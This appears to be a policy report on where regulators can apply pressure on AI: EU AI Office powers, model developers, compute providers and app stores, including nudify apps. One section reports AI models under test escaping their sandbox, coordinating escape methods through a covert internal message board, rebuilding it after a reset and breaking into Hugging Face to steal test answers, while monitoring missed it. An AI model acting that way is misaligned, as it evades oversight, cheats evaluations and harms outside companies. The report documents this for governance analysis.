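Even when a harm does appear in the text, the volume of requests makes it hard to detect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer handles 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are part of a cyberattack. A filter that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day and 90 real ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. The developer can improve on this by looking at accounts instead of single requests, since an attacker's account should trigger far more alarms than its share, but this would not catch a careless clinic, which would trigger none.

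### What the AI Office can do to a developer

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office could only engage developers informally before 2 August 2026. Since then it has had four main powers, which 高 lists by article of the AI Act:

- demand documents and information (Article 91);
- evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92);
- order the developer to make changes, or to take the model off the market (Article 93);
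- impose fines (Article 101).

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters.

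Because there are few model developers, fines do not need to be enormous to deter them. Examining a developer takes much more work than examining an app builder. If it took ten times as long, 36 officials could still examine about 20 developers a year, so each of 30 developers would have a two-in-three chance of being examined. By the formula used for the garment workshops, a fine of half the amount saved would then cancel the gain from breaking the rules. For an app builder, the fine would have to be 18 times the amount saved.

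That assumes an examination finds every violation. If it finds only one in ten, the necessary fine rises to 14 times the gain, so access to the model and to internal records matters at least as much as the size of the fine.

The Office used its mildest power first. The letters of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk, the most capable class, received extra questions, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said these companies had not published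 the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests.

If a developer doesn't answer, the European Commission can issue another request, and a fine can follow if that also fails. The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool, so most developers will probably face meetings long before penalties. This approach suits a small office, provided that developers believe the later steps will come. Los Angeles manufacturers, for example, stopped paying for monitoring once they expected no second embargo.

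The duties are narrower than the powers used to enforce them. All developers must document their models, pass certain information to the firms that build on them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). None of these duties makes a developer responsible for an app builder that never tested for missing allergies, and national authorities oversee most such products.

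Developers' duty to inform app builders is the most useful connection between the two. An app builder can't sensibly test for a weakness that the developer knows about but hasn't disclosed. The AI Office has opened a channel for app builders to report developers that break the rules, which gives it informants at little cost. Builders may hesitate to report a company whose model they need, but the Office promises confidentiality.

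### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Two models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the breach and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

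OpenAI did not discover the problem through the system designed to detect it. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises a talk that two OpenAI staff gave in August. Copies of the model had been using an internal software tool as a message board to share ways out of the test environment. Staff learned of this only after about two months, when heavy traffic caused an outage. They reset the board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the sharing resumed and eventually led to the Hugging Face incident. Some of the models' written reasoning seems to have described the actions as illegitimate, but nobody had picked it out from millions of test runs.

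Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that an agent had attacked another company and "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before their incidents became public (Foo, 2026). Anthropic's was a separate incident in which its models hacked into three companies' systems during tests. Herbosch (2026) also writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI told the AI Office. Benifei's complaint therefore seems fair if "we" means members of Parliament, but not if it includes the Office.

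Still, the Office knew only what the companies chose to tell it. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association of small technology firms, objected that a company's report on its own failure is not verification. Australia fared worse, as its government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

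Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. Küsters argues that it probably did not, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the duty to report serious incidents covers models already on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already released and available in Europe. Herbosch concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

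The exemption is a serious gap because developers run their most dangerous tests before release. Küsters suggests closing it through guidance or the EU's code of practice, and points to aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones.

In October, the AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent formal requests about both incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt this reading. If a court rejected it, the Office would have little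 power over what developers do before release.

### Nineteen days without two models

The US government acted faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. A presidential order the same month called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) covers both the withdrawal and the order and, as its title indicates, treats the system as licensing in practice.

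The withdrawal worked like a hot goods embargo because it hurt the developer at once. A few officials with this kind of power can get a large company's attention quickly. By comparison, the AI Office took three weeks after gaining its powers to send its first questions, and it had not opened formal proceedings nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in.

But withdrawing a model affects every customer, including those that have tested their products carefully. The garment embargo covered only goods sewn by underpaid workers, and a manufacturer knew how to end it. If a regulator withdrew a model because its summaries omitted allergies, every hospital using it would lose the summaries, including hospitals where doctors check each one. Officials would soon come under pressure to reverse the withdrawal, and developers would know this.

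Other firms also learned little from the American episode, because a developer that doesn't know what triggers a withdrawal can't change its conduct to avoid one. As late as November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The AI Office can also order a model off the market. The threat would be more credible if the Office published a list of smaller steps it could take first, such as a ban on signing new customers or the suspension of one function, with the condition for lifting each.

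### Open-weight models as a way round

A customer who dislikes a developer's terms can download an open-weight model instead. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced one called Kimi K3. According to The Next Web, developers ranked it above GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 in a blind coding comparison. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October, and anyone could download it from 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by 3 December K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on a general index of capability. Overall, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, though they sometimes win on a particular test.

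A lag of some months between closed and open models matters for the most dangerous capabilities. If a new closed model can find software flaws that no earlier model could, its developer's controls give defenders that long to repair them. The lag doesn't help a clinic that uses an app to summarise notes, because that task doesn't require the newest model. An app builder that wants to avoid a developer's testing rules would give up very little by switching to an open model.

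App builders that move to a large open-weight model need expensive hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it needs about 2.8 terabytes of fast memory just to load. Most small app builders would have to rent such machines, so a regulator could also apply pressure to the compute provider. Smaller open-weight models run on cheaper equipment and may be good enough for many products.

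An open-weight developer can still choose what to train a model on before releasing it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Even after filtering, the model scored far above the previous version's 33%.

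Users may be able to undo part of such a restriction. Williams and colleagues report that researchers have removed the safety training of downloadable models at low cost while keeping most of the models' ability. They also cite an analysis of techniques for improving a finished model, which found that most of them raised its scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

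A regulator could fine Moonshot or order it to stop offering the model in Europe, but copies already on other people's machines would keep working. The Act partly reflects this limit. Teichmann explains that it relaxes some duties for developers that release their weights, because they have given up control over later use, and moves the burden to whoever adapts or deploys the model. It is sensible to place the burden on those who have control, but a small regulator must then oversee thousands of firms again.

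The relaxation also gives developers a reason to give up control, just as a franchisor could escape a duty by exercising less control over its franchisees. A better rule would require tests before release, while the developer can still decide what to publish.

### Reaching modified models through the original developer

Williams and colleagues ask how a regulator should handle downstream developers, meaning anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's model. There are thousands of them, from individuals to multinationals. Hugging Face alone hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of other models. The paper compares three responses: regulating downstream developers directly, making the original developer limit the risks of modification, and relying on guidance and ordinary liability law.

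It favours voluntary guidance now, and duties on original developers whenever legislators regulate them. Direct duties on modifiers would come later, and only for those that could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. An original developer could, for instance, refuse fine-tuning on dangerous material or restrict which functions customers may change. This would appeal to a regulator with 36 officials because it could supervise 30 firms instead of thousands.

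The paper acknowledges that original developers can't predict every modification, and that if their safeguards fail, the regulator may have no power over the firm that made the change. Developers may also forbid harmless modifications to protect themselves. Regulating modifiers directly has the opposite problem, because they may not know enough about the underlying model to find the risks they have created.

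If the strict duties fall only on whoever trains the original model, a company could also evade them by releasing a modest model and having a subsidiary add the risky abilities through fine-tuning. The law can reduce this risk by treating companies under common ownership as one developer, though this would not cover a cooperating company with separate owners.

Entrenchment is harder to prevent. A large developer can afford lawyers and testing teams, and it can use safety rules as a reason to refuse customers that might become rivals. A developer that builds its own notes program would have an interest in finding competing programs unsafe. The regulator could require developers to apply the same published tests to their own products as to their customers', and to give reasons for each refusal. This would take much less staff time than testing the products directly.

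On balance, the case for starting with the original developer is good for closed models, where the developer keeps control of access, but weak for open-weight ones. The paper also leaves aside firms that use an unmodified model for a specific purpose, so most of its proposals would not cover a notes program that relies on such a model and a careless choice of pages.

### Harms within and beyond a developer's reach

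Developers differ from the other candidates most clearly in the kind of harm they can prevent, as the following cases illustrate.

| Harm | What the developer can do | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own agents attack another company during a test | Contain, monitor and stop the test | Behaviour that its monitoring misses |
| A customer uses a closed model for cyberattacks | Refuse requests, ban the account, check identity | Resold access, open-weight models |
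| The model overlooks allergies in every medical program | Correct the model | Programs that stay on an older version or use another model |
| A program never sends the page with the allergy | Warn app builders and supply tests | The omission itself, which it cannot see |
| An employer rejects applicants without reading their applications | Forbid this in its terms | Almost every case, since it cannot see who reads what |
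| Somebody strips the safeguards from a downloaded model | Limit the model's abilities before release | Everything after the download |

Pass-through should be high when the developer can make the change itself. If it corrects how its model handles allergies, every customer on the new version gets the fix automatically, much as one signature at a franchisor's headquarters removed a no-poach clause from every outlet. A correction to the model would probably clear even the 18% threshold in the earlier example of a developer with 500 customers, but a demand that customers run their own tests might not.

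To detect the missing page, a developer could supply a set of invented patient records, each with an allergy on a different page, and require every medical customer to run its program on them and return the summaries. The developer would know what each summary should contain, so it could spot omissions that it could never find in ordinary traffic. A customer could still run the test on a better version of the program than the one it sells, so the regulator would need to repeat the test on a few products in use.

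## Testing compute providers as the chokepoint

Developers give up control of an open-weight model when they publish it, but they first have to train it on somebody's machines. The most capable models need thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Few firms can afford to buy that many, so developers often rent them from a compute provider, which measures each customer's use to bill for it. Curl and Rozenshtein point out in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) that regulators could use the same measurements at little extra cost.

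Renting on this scale is hard to hide from the provider. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the most capable class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The H100, a chip that NVIDIA announced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 calculations a second in practice, so a developer would need about 2,900 of them for 100 days to reach that threshold. At $2 per chip per hour, they would cost about $14 million.

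### Four jobs for a provider

The fullest proposal for using this layer comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They give compute providers four "governance capacities":

- Securing: protecting customers' models and data against theft and attack.
- Keeping records: noting who the customers are and how much computing each one uses.
- Verifying: checking a customer's identity and whether its use matches what it has declared, such as whether a training run passed a reporting threshold.
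- Enforcing: limiting or cutting off customers that break the rules, such as a developer without a required licence.

A security requirement would add the least new work for compute providers, since they already spend heavily on security to keep their customers. Requiring basic records would add little for much the same reason. These records would also help investigators after an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because if an intruder works from rented machines, the provider's records can lead to the customer who rented them.

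Verifying and enforcing require more of a provider, which has to judge its customers and sometimes turn away their money. Heim and colleagues would apply these duties only to customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They would also treat a company that trains models in its own data centres as its own provider, so Google or Meta could not avoid the duties by calling the work internal.

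### What the bill shows

A provider knows which chips each customer rents, for how long, and who pays. From basic data on how the hardware is running, it can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, according to Heim and colleagues. It can't tell what data went into the training or which safety tests the developer ran, unless it can read the customer's code and data. Jason Matheny, as chief executive of the research institute RAND, suggested that cloud companies could screen the process as well as the customer, to distinguish work on a medicine from work on a cyber weapon (United States Studies Centre). Heim and colleagues think confidential computing, a technique that needs more research, might one day let customers prove such details without revealing the rest.

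This limit matters most for ordinary products. Suppose a company runs its medical notes program on Kimi K3, the open-weight model that needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory. It would have to rent at least 35 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. A company that ranks job applications with the same model would rent the same hardware and receive the same bill. Neither bill would show that a summary had left out an allergy or that nobody had read the bottom thirty applications. Compute providers can therefore help a regulator find out who is training large models, but they are badly placed to help it detect unfair hiring or unsafe medical advice.

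### Few providers, most of them American

Compute providers give a regulator good coverage of AI developers. Curl and Rozenshtein write that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud operate the infrastructure that most developers use. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that the three received 30%, 20% and 13% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025. That market includes storage and ordinary servers, and specialised firms such as CoreWeave rent out little besides AI chips, so the three companies' shares of rented AI chips may be quite different.

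A compute provider can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a ban on selling chips takes time to have an effect. But the provider can't correct a model, and cutting off a customer stops every product the customer runs on those machines.

How much pressure a regulator can put on compute providers depends on where it is. Heim and colleagues name nine of the largest providers, six American and three Chinese, including companies that mainly serve themselves. The US government can also threaten the providers' supply of chips, most of which depend on American technology. A European regulator has no comparable power over them, and the AI Act places no duties on a company merely for renting out computing power. Any new European duty would need legislation, which some of the world's largest companies would resist.

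### From identifying customers to licensing access

The United States first turned to cloud companies in response to hacking. An executive order of January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to make them verify the identity of their foreign customers, and a 2023 order added a requirement to report foreign customers that train large AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule covering both requirements on 29 January 2024 (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024).

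Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it used to access the service (National Law Review). They would also have had to identify the people who really controlled the customer. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, also lists duties to keep the records for two years and certify compliance every year.

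A provider would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that it knew could result in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from wilful blindness. This would have removed some of the incentive to stay ignorant, which weakens other kinds of liability for lead firms.

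The proposal has stalled. President Trump repealed the 2023 order in January 2025, though he had issued the 2021 order himself in his first term. Curl and Rozenshtein described customer identification as "in flux" in March 2026. A separate plan to make companies report large computing clusters was no longer going ahead by then. VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, wrote in its blog post *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* that by January 2026 the bureau had made customer checks a condition of some export licences for advanced chips.

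The bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in a third country. An export control rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap, which the proposal had not done.

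Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. Those already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or face future export restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). Sellers and data centres must also investigate who owns their customers. The rule is open for comment until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

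"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, about a quarter of the number in the 100-day example.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, but the provider's limited view makes the exemption hard to check. A retailer could rent 5,000 chips to train a recommender system and use some of them to train a language model. The provider would see heavy training either way and would have to rely largely on the customer's word about what it was training.

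Of the four capacities, American rules now require verification and, through the licence requirement, a form of enforcement. But these rules depend on a customer's nationality and don't address whether a model is safe. A separate rule of October 2024 advanced security by letting the bureau approve trusted overseas data centres in advance (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*). A general record-keeping requirement is still only a proposal.

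Congress may go further. Two House members, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced a Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026 that would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily (IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026)). Voluntary reporting would suit willing providers but give the others no reason to look for misuse. In November, Republicans joined Democrats in pledging tighter chip controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

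### Four ways round

Smuggling puts chips entirely beyond the provider's control. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the restricted NVIDIA chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is around a million chips. The two estimates may cover different years or routes.

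Prosecutors do catch some smugglers. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Members of the scheme had replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented company. Such cases take large investigations, and a regulator with 36 officials and no criminal investigators couldn't attempt many.

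Renting chips abroad was legal for Chinese companies until November, so the chips they used that way were not smuggled. SemiAnalysis says the new rule has already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business. It also expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them overseas. Other regulators face a similar risk that developers will move to providers in countries without reporting duties. Heim and colleagues say that, for this reason, their scheme depends on several countries adopting it.

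A customer could also split its work, as the developer in the earlier example could by renting 725 chips in each of four data centres, each of which would be under the American threshold. The rule adds together "linked" data centres that share work over a network, but it's not clear that this would cover four providers whose only connection is a customer. Splitting slows training, because chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly and the links between distant buildings are slow. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs needed chips in the same place. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, since each user's request can go to a different building.

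The most serious problem for any threshold is that training a model to a given level of performance takes less and less computing power. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the amount needed had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10^25 calculations would take about 1.25 × 10^24 two years later. On 760 H100s, the original training run would last more than a year and the later one about seven weeks.

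Restricting access to chips may even speed up these efficiency gains. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the efficiency of the Chinese developer DeepSeek may partly result from its limited access to chips. A regulator could regularly lower the threshold to keep up, but each reduction would bring in more customers with nothing to report. Compute providers are therefore most useful for finding whoever is currently training the largest models, and least useful for tracking last year's capabilities as they spread to smaller developers.

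### What screening achieves at banks

Banks have done a similar job for decades. They verify customers' identities, keep records, report suspicious payments to the authorities, and can refuse or freeze accounts. Heim and colleagues use banks as a model and note that far fewer companies can host the training of an advanced AI model than can open a bank account.

The results at banks are discouraging. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol 2020) estimated that the whole system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover from criminals. The cost comparison is harsh because it ignores the crimes that screening deterred, and the 0.1% figure is uncertain because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. Even if the true benefit were ten times the amount recovered, the costs would still be more than ten times the benefit.

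Cloud companies feared a similar result from the 2024 proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure firms, objected that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without collecting information from all of them, including Americans. It also complained that the proposal offered no safe harbour, meaning steps that would protect a provider from penalties. Without one, a provider has good reason to report anything doubtful, and officials then have to read it. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, added that the government had published little evidence that the rule was needed or would work.

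The objection about collecting everybody's data is a good one against a rule based on nationality, but much weaker against one based on the amount of computing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has a million customers and 50 of them rent more than 1,000 chips. Checking all million at $10 each costs $10 million and confirms little beyond a name and a payment card. Checking the 50 at $20,000 each costs $1 million and can include a visit to each customer. The provider already knows which 50 they are from their bills. These checks would miss hackers who need only a few machines, so a law meant to stop them would need a different approach.

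### Screening one's rivals

The largest compute providers compete with customers they would have to screen, which banks seldom do. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and sells Gemini models that compete with Anthropic's. Microsoft and Amazon also build models. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so all three would have to police developers in which they have a financial stake.

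A provider may overlook a breach by a developer in which it holds shares, particularly if that developer is also one of its biggest customers. It may also be quick to suspend a rival. Even accurate records have commercial value, because a sudden rise in a competitor's use of computing power suggests that a new model is on the way. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that detailed tracking could expose trade secrets such as training techniques.

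Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining these ties in 2024. Heim and colleagues expected their proposal to have little effect on competition, because it would cover only a few very large customers and the providers able to support very large workloads. That addresses the worry about burdening small firms, but not the worry about Google deciding whether Anthropic has broken a rule.

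A regulator can reduce the conflict by giving the provider less to decide. The provider would report a few fixed items, such as the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates, and officials would interpret them. It would file the same report on its own training runs. Except in an emergency, it would cut off a customer only on the regulator's written order, which the customer could challenge. This rule would also limit officials, who might otherwise use access to computing power against companies the government dislikes, a risk Curl and Rozenshtein also raise.

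Officials can check the reports against shipping records. If NVIDIA has delivered 50,000 chips to a provider and the reports account for 30,000, an official can ask how the other 20,000 are being used. Some may be idle or rented out in small lots, but a provider hiding its own training run, or that of a developer it part-owns, would have to explain the gap.

### The gain for 36 officials

The clearest gain for the AI Office would be a way to check what developers declare. A developer counts its own training calculations, and that count helps decide whether the Act's most demanding duties apply to it. The compute provider's bill is a second count that the developer did not prepare. The Office could ask for these bills without a new law when it demands documents from a developer, though a developer that trains on its own machines has none.

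Requiring providers to report would also reveal developers that had never contacted the Office. Suppose ten providers each sent a monthly list of the customers that had used more than a set amount of computing. Two full-time officials could check the 120 lists a year against the developers the Office already knows. On the assumptions used for developers, this would take about as much staff time as examining one of them. The Office would also learn of a large training run months before the model reached the market, when the law gives it few other ways of finding out.

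The two officials would learn nothing useful about app builders from the lists, so pass-through for harms such as a missing allergy would be close to zero.

The other gain is emergency shutdown. If a model copies itself to rented machines, or a developer can't or won't stop a dangerous system, the provider can turn off the machines without the developer's help. Heim and colleagues give a self-spreading AI system as an example of what enforcement might cover. Emergency shutdown works only if an official can reach somebody at the provider at any hour and both sides have already agreed who may give the order and in what circumstances. A small regulator might need a few weeks to settle those terms with ten providers.

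## Testing app stores as the chokepoint

An app store receives the product itself, with a description and the developer's name, before anyone can download it, whereas a compute provider can't tell from a customer's bill what the product does. Most phones outside China get their apps from Apple's App Store or Google Play, so a very large number of app builders reach their customers through two companies.

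Reviewers at Apple and Google check new apps and updates against published rules. A store can reject an update, delist an app or close the developer's account, which removes all of that developer's apps. The stores also handle payments. The companies keep up to 30% of what users spend inside an app, according to *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, a report by the Tech Transparency Project, an American advocacy group.

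### AI use that never touches a store

ChatGPT was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in 2025, by Apple's ranking. But downloads don't measure how much AI use passes through the stores, because someone who installed the app may mostly use the same account in a laptop browser. The companies that run chatbots know how much of their use comes through apps. A regulator should write to the ten largest for these figures before it relies on the stores to regulate chatbots.

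App stores cover very little of the AI that hospitals, banks and employers use on patients, borrowers and job applicants. Hospital and hiring software mostly runs in a browser, and programs that send text directly to a model developer's API don't involve a phone.

Consumers can bypass app stores too. Android users can install apps from elsewhere, Apple has had to allow rival stores in the EU since 2024, and many services run as ordinary websites. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites an earlier study of 20 websites that turn ordinary photos into fake nudes.

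### Apps that make fake nudes

Fake-nude or "nudify" apps are the best test of whether an app store can enforce rules, because both stores ban them and anyone can check whether one works. Daffalla and colleagues cite a count of fake-nude reports since 2023 that covers 90 schools and more than 600 students.

The app stores received lists of nudify apps several times in 2026. The Tech Transparency Project supplied them in January, in April for *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, and in October for *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026). San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters in July, according to Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026) summarises Wired's autumn investigation of a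 disguised network that the non-profit AI Forensics had uncovered.

| 2026 | What turned up | What the stores removed |
|---|---|---|
| January | 55 apps on Google Play, 47 on Apple's store | Google 31, Apple 28 |
| April | 20 of the 49 apps in Google's top search results, 18 of 46 in Apple's | Google 7, Apple 15 |
| July | 13 apps named in the San Francisco letters | Apple several |
| October | 135 apps that accounts for a 13-year-old could download | Both some |
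| November | More than 400 linked apps and domains | Apple 19, Google most of its share before Wired asked |

The stores act quickly when given a list of apps. In January, each took only days to remove more than half of the apps named. Apple later restored two of them, according to Bonifield (2026). Some developers fixed their apps without waiting for removal. Bizo Mobile, a Polish company, updated the Android version of its dress-up app four days before the January report came out. By April, two other apps from the January list no longer produced nudes, though both still put women in bikinis.

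But new lists of apps kept appearing, which shows that each removal dealt with the apps named and left others like them in place. The lengths of the lists don't show a trend, since the April search took the top ten results for seven terms and the October search took the top fifteen for fourteen. The San Francisco letters are the clearest case of a public authority pressing the stores directly, and Pal (2026) reports in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that Apple responded by removing several apps. Three months later, someone using a 13-year-old's account could still find dozens.

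Search results improved more. In April, searching for "nudify" brought up working apps, and both stores ran ads for such apps in some results. By October both had blocked that word and three others.

Removing an app from a store also has a limited effect, since it mostly stops new downloads. The removed apps kept working on the Tech Transparency Project's test phones. A model developer that closes an app's account stops the service for every user at once.

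According to the October report, the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, compared with 705 million downloads and $117 million for the apps on the January list. The October searches included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", so the larger totals probably come from popular general-purpose editors, and most of their users may never have made a nude image of anyone.

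### What a reviewer can see

Apple told Wired that the disguised apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers then changed the website each app drew its content from. The stores' main defence is that they can approve an app but can't watch what happens inside it later.

The defence is mostly fair for the disguised network. On installation, each app sent a server the user's language and where the user had come from, which determined whether the user got a harmless version or an explicit one. Clicking an explicit advertisement on Facebook or Instagram before installing seems to have been one trigger for the explicit version. A reviewer who arrived through the store would have seen a pet-portrait editor. Apple says it suspended tens of thousands of apps for this kind of "bait-and-switch" in a year, and in October it added a specific rule against the practice,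 with expulsion from its developer programme as a penalty (Rechsteiner's *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (2026)). Apple acknowledged that the practice was already prohibited. In *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, the software developer and blogger Tsai (2026) doubts that a stricter rule helps, since reviewers can only catch such apps after the fact.

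The rest of the evidence was in Meta's public ad library, where AI Forensics found more than 84,000 advertisements that fitted the network's pattern. AI Forensics used the linked websites to identify 444 app records, of which 27 were still on Google Play and 21 on Apple's store on 11 September. These figures come from *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能* (林, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Yam News. A regulator could match advertisements with store listings in the same way without asking either store for anything.

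The defence fails for apps that hide nothing. Daffalla and colleagues searched both stores for "face swap" and tested the 155 apps that let a user put any face on any body. They gave each app four pairs of AI-generated pictures, each pairing a clothed person with a nude one, and varied sex and skin tone. On Apple's store 80% of the apps made all four fake nudes, and on Google Play 59% did. None of the store descriptions mentioned this use, so a reviewer who only read descriptions would miss them all, while one who tried the same four pairs would have caught the 109 apps that made all four fakes.

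If each app takes 15 minutes, one official could run the whole test in a week. The pictures need to vary, because 16 apps refused some pairs and accepted others, and half of those 16 failed only on people with dark skin. Reface, with more than 100 million Android installs, was one of these. Its lawyer told the Tech Transparency Project that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it fully compliant. The researchers may have tested an earlier version, or Google's investigation may have been less thorough than theirs.

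One explanation Daffalla and colleagues offer for the difference between the stores is that Google has a written rule requiring apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, and Apple had no equivalent. If the rule explains the whole difference, it changed about 21 in every 100 apps, close to the improvement at Gap's factories. That assumption favors the rule, because different kinds of developer may choose different stores. The samples are also small, so the true difference could be anywhere between about 7 and 36 points. Even with the rule, 59% of the Android apps broke it, which suggests that Google wasn't testing for compliance.

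### The two apps that stayed

Around the new year, users of X found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would undress women in photographs. On 9 January three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok from their app stores until X dealt with the violations (Reuters, *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app*, 2026). Neither company did so.

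Apple had privately threatened to remove Grok. It told the senators in a letter, later obtained by NBC News, that it had found both X and Grok in breach and asked for a plan to improve moderation. It rejected the first Grok update. In the next round, it decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app, according to MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). It accepted a later version of Grok.

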